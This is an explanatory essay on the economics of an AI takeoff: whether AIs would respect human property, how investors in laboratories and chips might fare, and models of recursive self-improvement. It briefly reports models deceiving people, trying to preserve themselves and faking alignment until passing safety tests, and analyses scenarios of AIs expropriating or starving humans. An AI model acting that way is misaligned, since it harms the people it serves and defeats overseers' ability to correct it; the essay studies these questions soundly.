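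Assadi's main historical evidence is war communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt after 1917 to confiscate nearly all of Russia's land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Confiscation cannot account for the whole collapse, because Russia was fighting a civil war at the same time. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the country needed, and confiscation might do far less damage if the owners did no work.

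Patel, Trammell's co-author, also argues for giving AIs a stake in the existing system. He accepts that AIs will outcompete people economically, so he thinks people's whole future depends on laws and contracts surviving. At the start, people will own almost everything AIs need, including chips, factories and power stations. AIs that leased factories from people would grow faster than AIs that set up their own society in a desert, so the law-abiding AIs should outcompete the others.

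Patel compares people after takeoff to retired Americans. Someone with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support them, because leaving the country or becoming an outlaw would be worse. At a tax rate of 99%, many would leave. He concludes that governments should tax and regulate AIs lightly enough to keep them inside the system. If large democracies make AI too hard to use, he expects the growth to happen in places without such controls.

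### Whether AIs could keep property for themselves

Filan objects in the AXRP interview that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything from people. If people produce nothing and every AI produces something, AIs could agree that only useful parties may own things, and no working AI would then have to fear losing its own property.

Assadi replies that AIs that are useful now may soon become obsolete. He imagines three kinds of AI, from weak to strong. If the strong ones take people's property because people are useless, the weakest AIs will expect the same treatment when better models eventually replace them. They might stop working, demand higher pay, or threaten to destroy the computers that the strong AIs hoped to seize. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete could therefore lose more than they gain from expropriation.

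This answer holds only if AIs keep improving long after they overtake people, and if old AIs remain separate from new ones, with savings of their own. Filan suggests that developers might instead design AIs that are easy to upgrade. An AI could then stay useful forever and would never be in the position of a human retiree. Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks this would be harder because nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

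AIs could also exclude people for being human, whether or not they are useful. Assadi doesn't think such a rule would last, but property systems have excluded whole groups before. The Spanish had elaborate property law when they took the Aztecs' gold. Assadi compares ending the ownership of AIs to ending the ownership of slaves. When the United States abolished slavery, most slaveholders received no compensation, and other owners kept their land and shares. Governments can evidently cancel one kind of claim without making every other owner feel unsafe, provided everyone can see which claims are being cancelled.

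Patel's comparison has a similar weakness. Workers who support the old expect to be old one day, but AIs do not expect to become human. The old can also vote. A commenter on Patel's essay could think of hardly any group that kept its political power after losing all its economic power, and cited Europe's aristocracy as one that lost both. The commenter also thinks AIs might challenge the transfers in court. People could then lose their income through lawsuits and new legislation, without any AI breaking the law.

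### When human work costs more than it is worth

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs that destroy the people they trade with lose the gains from that trade, so the argument does not depend on AIs worrying about precedents. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in the time she saves. Similarly, an AI might hire people to look after its servers so that it could use its own computing power for something more valuable.

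The principle assumes, however, that the stronger party can't take the weaker party's resources. Suppose an AI uses 2 units of energy to maintain a server, while a person who does the job needs 10 units to stay alive. If the AI is short of energy, no wage could make the deal worthwhile, and the AI would do better to take the person's energy supply. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that such an AI would let people "starve in the dark". If the AI is short of computer chips instead, people are much safer, because they don't need advanced chips to live.

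Much therefore depends on which resource is scarce, and that could change over time. The two authors hope that a powerful AI would solve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, but that would take time, and the AI might get energy sooner by seizing existing power stations. AIs might also trade with people for land or machines, but this trade would stop once the AIs had bought what they wanted.

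A foreseeable end to trade undermines cooperation well before trade stops. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires a game with no known final round. If both sides knew when people would stop being useful, each would expect an attack at that point and want to strike just before it. The same reasoning would apply to the round before that, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date weakens this effect, but an AI that is improving quickly may have a fairly good idea of when it will no longer need people.

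The evidence that trade promotes peace among people is encouraging, but it doesn't cover relations between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite, and an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In all these cases, both sides were human, and neither could expect the other's work to become permanently worthless.

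### What investors would give up

Giving AIs property rights would itself void an important claim, a laboratory's ownership of its models. A laboratory's shares are valuable largely because it owns its models and keeps what they earn. If a model could demand wages and work for someone else, its developer would lose much of that income. Assadi says people could own "basically anything except AI", so investors in data centres and chip factories would keep their assets.

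Filan asks in the AXRP interview why anyone would then pay to train a model. Assadi suggests that developers could train models that choose to hand over their wages, or that the law could give the developer a partial stake in each model's earnings. Filan finds the first idea odd, since a developer that could make an AI so generous could presumably make it safe without giving it rights. He thinks something like a 10% tax is more workable. At that rate, a laboratory that needed $100 billion in annual profit to justify its share price would need models earning $1 trillion a year after costs.

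Some measures to deter an AI attack would cost investors even more. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency. Using it would badly harm AIs, while most people could manage with ordinary computers. But the owners of the chip factories would lose all the property that the system was meant to protect.

### What AI behaviour could reveal

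Researchers can already test some of the assumptions behind these arguments. Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that AIs have goals, plan ahead and respond to incentives. They cite experiments in which leading models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves when doing so served a goal they had been given. In another study, Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with unwanted goals, and the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its safety tests. This is good evidence that a model can hide a goal, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces goals that a model would hide, because the researchers created this one themselves.

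Testing whether AIs would respect property would need a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give AIs their own money and computing time, let them trade for months with weaker partners, and then make those partners useless to them. If the AIs kept honouring old debts even when they could safely default, that would support Assadi's view. If they honoured debts to other AIs but defaulted on debts to people, that would support the objection that AIs would exclude people. Researchers could also vary whether chips or energy were scarce, to see whether AIs stop cooperating when Salib and Goldstein's model predicts they will.

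Current models may be poor subjects for such tests. Assadi told AXRP that it makes no sense to give property to a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, because the AIs he has in mind would have desires that persist across situations. He thinks Anthropic could easily train a model to hand over its wages. Filan expects this to become harder as models learn to work coherently for longer, perhaps for six months at a time, but he declined to make a firm prediction. A deceptive AI might also keep paying while it was weak and stop once nobody could make it pay. Researchers who study the internal workings of models may eventually be able to tell such an AI from an honest one, though Filan says their methods are not yet as good as he would like.

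## The view that ownership survives but investors earn little

In the third view of a takeoff, courts keep enforcing ownership and AI does an enormous amount of useful work, but people who own shares in laboratories and data centres today do badly. Trammell and Patel argue that income will move from workers to capital, but their argument concerns all capital, including machines not yet built. Today's investors own particular chips, models and companies, and could lose money on them while capital owners as a group become far richer. The gains might go instead to customers, later investors or the owners of scarce land and power.

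### Competition and the price of AI

If two companies sell models that do the same job, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, until the price barely covers the cost of running the models. They have already spent the money on training, so that expense doesn't stop them from cutting prices. Customers then get most of the benefit, and investors may never recover the cost of development.

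Prices for a given capability have fallen, but estimates of how fast differ enormously. Companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests, fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because newer models often write far more before they answer, and finds that the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the most cost-effective models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for capability, and finds a fall of only about 40% a year. It also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task falls by a factor of about 13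 a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Price after a year of something that costs $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | $11 to $0.11 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | about $8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | $10 to $20 |
| Zhu | List price per token across all models, adjusted for capability | about $60 |

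The first three estimates describe what a customer could pay by always switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's estimate covers the market as a whole, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026 and could not establish that a completed task had become cheaper. The data for the task comparison were limited, because they used token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month.

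Customers who insist on the best model have not seen their bills fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these costs are a lasting burden, since a company pays them every time a model is used. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability soon drops. If so, a laboratory can charge a high price for a new capability only briefly.

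Sellers don't necessarily earn less when prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the fall to cheaper production, with better algorithms alone cutting costs by a factor of about three a year. If the price of a task falls from $10 to $1 and its cost from $8 to 80 cents, the seller still keeps 20% of the price but must sell ten times as many tasks to earn the same profit.

Open-weight models put the most pressure on a laboratory's margins, because anyone can download and run them. Several companies can host the same model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Narrower tests later in 2026 showed lags of about seven months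 in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lag does not seem to be shrinking, though these tests differ too much to show that it is growing.

Open-weight models are also much cheaper. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest one completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it has an interest in the subject. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

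The lag before an equally good open-weight model appears limits how long a laboratory can charge extra for a new model. Suppose a model earns $2 billion a month above its running costs during that lag and nothing afterward. A four-month lead then brings in $8 billion and a seven-month lead $14 billion, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on development would lose money in the first case and make a profit in the second. Real customers don't all switch immediately, which makes a lead more valuable.

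### What faster progress does to installed chips

Better software can make an existing chip more or less valuable, depending on how far the price of each task falls. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour by doing 100 tasks at 10 cents each, and new software triples its output to 300 tasks. If the price falls to 5 cents, the chip earns $15 an hour. If the price falls to 2 cents, it earns $6. Its earnings stay the same if the price falls to a third of the original.

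The outcome depends on demand, because competitors will install the same software and total supply will triple too. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is about 1.6, customers will buy three times as much at half the price, and chip owners gain. If it is about 0.7, customers will buy three times as much only when the price falls to a fifth, and chip owners lose. Owners as a group gain whenever the elasticity is above 1.

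Better chips are worse for owners of existing chips than better software is, because a new chip adds to supply without improving the old ones. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), the investment firm Research Affiliates reported that rents for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell from almost $8 an hour in 2024 to less than $3 in late 2025, and to less than $1 in part of the market in early 2026. The firm concluded that such a chip earns a good return for about three years, although hyperscalers spread its cost over five or six. On that basis, about $215 billion of the $650 billion that four hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026 would add to their capital, and the rest would replace equipment that had lost its value.

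Later prices contradict the forecast of a steady decline. Between January and October 2026, rents rose by 35% for the H100 and by 160% for the newer H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and the exact level of H100 rents is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported transactions at $2.74 an hour and advertised rates of $3.53 in the same month. The difference from early 2026 is still large. An H100 that is busy 60% of the time, as Research Affiliates assumed, earns about $5,300 a year at $1 an hour and $14,400 at $2.74.

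Rents rose even though supply was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so demand must have grown faster. Ornn argues that open-weight models contributed to this demand, because customers can run them cheaply on older chips. Competition from these models can therefore help the owners of old data centres even when it hurts a laboratory's shareholders.

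A shortage of chips can end, and a shortage of electricity can make old but working chips worthless. Research Affiliates describes a data centre that can draw no more than 50 megawatts. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, the owner can double the centre's output by replacing every old chip, and any old chip left in place uses power that a better one could use. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* reports that some industry experts doubt anyone will ever train two frontier models in the same data centre, because the equipment would be out of date by the time the first model was finished.

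### Dilution

A laboratory's shareholder can own a shrinking part of a growing company. Suppose she holds 1%, and the company raises money three times, each time by issuing new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company. If she buys none of them, she keeps 80% of her percentage each time:

$$1\% \times 0.8^3 = 0.512\%$$

The company must become worth 1.95 times as much before her shares regain their original value.

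Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't by itself make existing shareholders poorer. Suppose an investor owns 1% of a company worth 400, so her holding is worth 4. If the company sells new shares for 100 in cash, it is then worth 500, and she owns 0.8% of it, which is still worth 4. But if the company spends the 100 on chips and competition soon reduces their value to 50, her holding is worth only 3.6. A laboratory that must keep buying chips just to match its rivals could cause its shareholders a loss like this with every funding round.

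Dilution also depends on how highly investors value the company when it raises the money. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in November, raising about $81 billion. Its seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at that price, so the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion and the new shares made up between 5% and 6% of it. If the company had been worth only $100 billion before the sale, the new shares would have had to make up 45% of it to raise the same sum.

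Some dilution begins long before new shares appear, because laboratories also borrow through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of it to a rise in the value of such notes and similar instruments. That charge reflects gains that belonged to the holders of these instruments instead of the existing shareholders, not money Anthropic spent.

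Companies with large profits from other businesses may also need to sell shares. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, during a worldwide fall in technology shares. A company that sells shares when their price is low gives up more of the business for each dollar it raises.

### Land, power and fixed claims

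When AI becomes abundant, the inputs it still needs may become very expensive if their supply cannot grow quickly. Economists call such inputs scarce complements. Suppose a data centre can earn 100 a year, and its equipment, staff and required return cost 75. If dozens of companies could build one but only one site has a power connection, they will bid up to 25 a year for it. The site's owner then takes the whole surplus, and the company that builds the data centre earns no more than its required return.

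Electricity is already scarce in this sense. Research Affiliates reports that connecting a large new site to the grid takes five to seven years in many regions. Advanced chip plants also take years to build. This fits the model by Growiec and colleagues, in which physical capital becomes the bottleneck.

Suppliers already receive much of what customers pay for AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's figures. That was about 60% of its revenue, which Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at $16.8 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Chip companies including Nvidia and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, so they can profit from its success as both suppliers and owners.

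Choosing the right scarce asset in advance is hard. A suburban house is valuable mainly because people with wages want to live in it, so its price could fall if wages did. Land beside a large power station might become very valuable, but only until someone builds enough new power stations or finds a way to use less electricity. An investor who buys after everyone has noticed a shortage may also pay a price that already includes the whole expected gain.

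Bondholders receive fixed payments, so they miss the gains even when the borrower owns the assets that rise in value. A landlord who has let a site for 20 years at a fixed rent is in the same position, and so is a power company that has agreed to sell electricity at a fixed price.

Long contracts can shift both gains and losses to the buyer. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, while The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Where these contracts fix the price, Anthropic's shareholders will gain if computing becomes scarcer and lose if it becomes much cheaper, because the company will then pay above the market price for years.

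### Britain's railway boom

In the 1840s, British investors put enormous sums into railways and many lost heavily, although nobody cancelled their shares and the railways were very useful. William Quinn and John Turner describe the episode in *Boom and Bust* (2020). Excluding dividends, railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between their peak in 1845 and 1850.

Railway users did far better than shareholders. In *Railways and Economic Growth in England and Wales, 1840–1870* (1970), the economic historian Gary Hawke estimated what it would have cost in 1865 to move the same people and goods without railways. The extra cost came to roughly 7% to 11% of national income, depending on how much passengers valued comfort. This overstates the benefit of the boom's lines, because it includes lines built before and after the boom and some people would have travelled less without railways.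 The benefit is still large, and it should be set against the shareholders' losses.

Research Affiliates sees the same pattern in the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Each telecom company built more capacity to avoid falling behind, prices collapsed, and investors bore the losses. Sequoia Capital describes a similar race among Microsoft, Amazon and Google, each responding to the others' spending. A hyperscaler may sensibly overbuild to protect an existing cloud business worth far more than the wasted equipment. Its AI data centres then earn a poor return, and the companies that rent them get cheap computing at its shareholders' expense.

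Research Affiliates estimates that railway tracks last 40 to 45 years and AI equipment about five. A railway company that survived the crash could wait decades for traffic to grow, but the owner of surplus chips has only a few years. Users would also have less time to use the cheap capacity, although the buildings and power connections would outlast the chips.

### Whether a leading laboratory could keep its margins

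Recursive self-improvement could undermine the argument from competition. If a laboratory's best model speeds up the laboratory's research, the laboratory may move further ahead each year and charge for work that no other model can do. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this is the company's core business plan, and he says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

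Suppose open-weight developers start four months behind, and AI triples the leader's pace of research while theirs stays the same. After a year, the leader has made three years of progress at the old pace and the open-weight developers have made one, so the gap has grown to 28 months. If each new model earns its premium for 28 months instead of four, even very expensive development could be profitable.

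The example assumes that rivals don't speed up too. When a laboratory sells its best model, competitors can buy it and use it in their research or train their own models on its answers. If the laboratory keeps the model to itself, it slows its rivals but gives up the sales. No laboratory had a secure lead in the third quarter of 2026. Zvi reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, slower than before, after rivals' models improved relative to its own.

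Anthropic's accounts nevertheless count against the simplest version of the third view, because the company became profitable while much cheaper models were on sale. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to the Indian Express. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June 2026, and Zvi gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the following quarter. Customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

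These accounts don't show why margins improved. Customers may have paid extra because Anthropic's models were better, or because computing power was scarce and any good model could sell at a high price. The company also spread its research costs over about 14 times as much revenue.

Three kinds of market data could help to separate these explanations. The first is the price of a completed task on the best closed model compared with the cheapest open-weight model of equal quality. Ornn's ratio of about five to one should shrink if competition is eroding margins, but it could also reflect reliability or customers' reluctance to switch. The second is the lag of open-weight models, measured repeatedly on the same difficult tasks, which should lengthen if self-improvement is giving the leader an advantage. The third, and most useful, is profits across companies. If a shortage of computing explains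 high margins, companies that host open-weight models should also have high margins, and everyone's margins should drop once chip rents fall. If a leading laboratory kept its margins through a long fall in chip rents while those hosts lost theirs, that would be good evidence that its lead was valuable in itself.

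## How quickly AI could improve itself

A laboratory may be able to widen its lead by using its AI to do research. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the one before. The balance between these two effects determines how quickly the lead grows, and most estimates of takeoff speed come from a model that compares them.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain innovation in general. Applied to AI, it follows the level of software, *A*, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing to reach a given level of ability. Its growth rate is

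$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory must quadruple its effort to double its pace. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is also 0.5, a laboratory whose software has become four times better progresses at half its old pace with the same effort.

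As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, continues at a constant rate if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. Even complete automation would therefore not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

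Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling then takes six months. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of about 7.5 years, at which point software in the model becomes infinitely good. If λ − β is 0.5, this takes about 20 months.

| λ − β | Each doubling takes | Pace has doubled after | Pace is tenfold after | Software is then better by a factor of | Model reaches infinity after |
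|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% as long as the last | 3.7 years | 6.7 years | 10 billion | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 71% as long as the last | 10 months | 18 months | 100 | 20 months |

An investor who buys on the day AI takes over the research and needs five years to recover her outlay would get all of it back before the end of the curve in the first case, but only about a third in the second. The acceleration is also much more gradual in the first case, where the pace has only tripled after five years.

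Real software would reach its limits before those dates. Some algorithms have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Limits matter most when λ − β is small, because in the first case software must become ten billion times better before it improves ten times as fast.

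Nobody has a good estimate of where those limits are. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), one of the authors asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and had reviewers check the guesses. That author agreed, in reply to comments, that the paper's simulations should have used a much wider range, which would also have made very dramatic explosions more likely.

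### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The example assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not do today. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present, partly automated loop could already sustain an acceleration. They break it into three links and multiply their strengths:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research effort gained from better AI}\times\text{AI ability gained from better software}>1$$

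The return to research equals λ divided by β. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the rate at which software improves by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability as a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, that gain must in turn double research effort, or progress will slow down. Each point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15%.

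The observed gain is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required multiplying it by about nine. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

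On these figures, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If that strength stayed constant, progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as growth in staff and chips could support alone. But progress would fade if the laboratory stopped adding staff and chips.

The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and the staff who reported it were using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. On the other hand, the tripling of software efficiency covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency across all stages improves tenfold each year. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the observed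 9%.

An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The middle link can also be estimated from a laboratory's budget. The larger the share of its research budget a laboratory spends on running AI researchers, the more it gains when they improve. Older estimates of how far better models can replace additional copies imply that, at the favourable end of the range, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget this way to reach the threshold. At the unfavourable end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No laboratory has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026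 that the part of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it may have started from almost nothing.

### Why other estimates are higher

Forethought has been more confident that automated research would accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) with 21 others, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

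Ho and Whitfill estimate that the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If it stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This closely matches the second row of the table above.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues arises because the former describe research today and the latter describe it after full automation. But they also differ on the return to research. If AI took over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would continue at a constant rate with a return of exactly 1 and accelerate with a return of 1.2. Past data are too poor to distinguish between these values with much confidence, because they depend on guesses about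 how much computing recent models used and how much of a laboratory's staff does research.

Other parts of the economy can strengthen the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors and the extra investment that higher output pays for. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's growth becomes infinite.

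Cunningham and colleagues show that, for AI progress to keep accelerating, the strengths of the software loop and the loops that run through revenue must add up to more than 1. If the software loop now contributes a little under 0.6, better AI would have to bring in enough extra chips and data to supply the rest. The revenue loops are slower because somebody has to build the factories and power stations. They also work only if laboratories can keep earning or raising money, so a collapse in AI revenue could end an acceleration that depends on them.

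### Computing power, chips and time

A laboratory can run millions of AI researchers and still make little progress if they have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tests how well research labour can replace computing power. In the baseline model it replaces computing power easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI progress from accelerating. The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow in size with the largest AI systems. In that case, labour can hardly replace computing power, so ten times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve little more.

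Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages, so they can't tell which model is right. The answer depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do so better, but small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

Software progress may itself depend on having more chips. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that most past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better software would be useless without a bigger training run, and AI ability would stop rising when the supply of chips stopped growing. But this pattern may have arisen because developers expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that worked well with them. A laboratory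 that could not buy more chips might look for methods that don't need them, and find some.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic acknowledges that chip factories, electricity grids or the connections between chips could limit progress, although it considers a stall unlikely. Local opposition is another constraint, and it forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

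Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. In the faster example, successive doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the acceleration would end with the third doubling, and software would then improve at a steady 16-fold a year. Laboratories can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much.

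### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Two research teams that do the same work produce barely more than one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models do not fully account for the limits of parallel research. They include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still assume that a large enough team could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes today, because they would have to build and test some changes before they knew what to try next.

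Trammell's model therefore includes the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. If these improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation might raise the pace of research without making it accelerate indefinitely. A historical return to research above 1 would then be necessary for an explosion on fixed chips but no longer sufficient.

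AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but they may also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and he thinks automation will probably still lead to a technological explosion. His argument is mainly a reason to distrust precise dates for that explosion.

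### Data and human judgement

AI models learn partly from text that people have written, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace beyond 2028. Developers have found a substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model makes many attempts and a program checks which ones succeed. AI research suits this method because an AI can quickly test whether a change makes training faster. Biology suits it much less because experiments on living things are slow and costly.

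An acceleration could stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work customers pay for. A laboratory in this position might report impressive research results without earning much more revenue. Narrow progress could still spread if, for instance, an AI discovered how to learn new jobs from very few examples.

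Tasks that only people can do may also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI doing more research on the same chips and AI taking over more of the tasks that now require people. If every task is essential and AI does 80% of them instantly, people can spend all their time on the other 20%, and research can go at most five times as fast, however efficient AI becomes. To double that limit, AI must take over half of the remaining human tasks. In the paper's model, more work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. This raises the limit, but efficiency gains still help less and less if the human tasks stay the same.

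People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. But Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never developed good judgement, each researcher could direct far more work. That would allow a large speed-up, but if choosing directions stayed at 5% of the work and only people could do it, research could reach at most 20 times its former speed. Anthropic also expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

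### What AI could do in 2026

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

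Those three models alone don't show an acceleration, since the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. A longer series is more informative, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Faster growth would also be weak evidence that AI was improving itself, because laboratories were buying many more chips over the same period.

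Results from inside the laboratories bear more directly on self-improvement. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the goal is fixed in advance and a computer can check every attempt, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

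METR got a less impressive result with NanoGPT, a small language model whose contributors compete to train it faster. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. AI agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but they made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. The result may be weaker because people had already found many of the easy improvements to NanoGPT. METR tracked the agents' progress in only one run, so another run might have gone further.

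Anthropic let AI agents choose their own experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not work as well on full-scale models.

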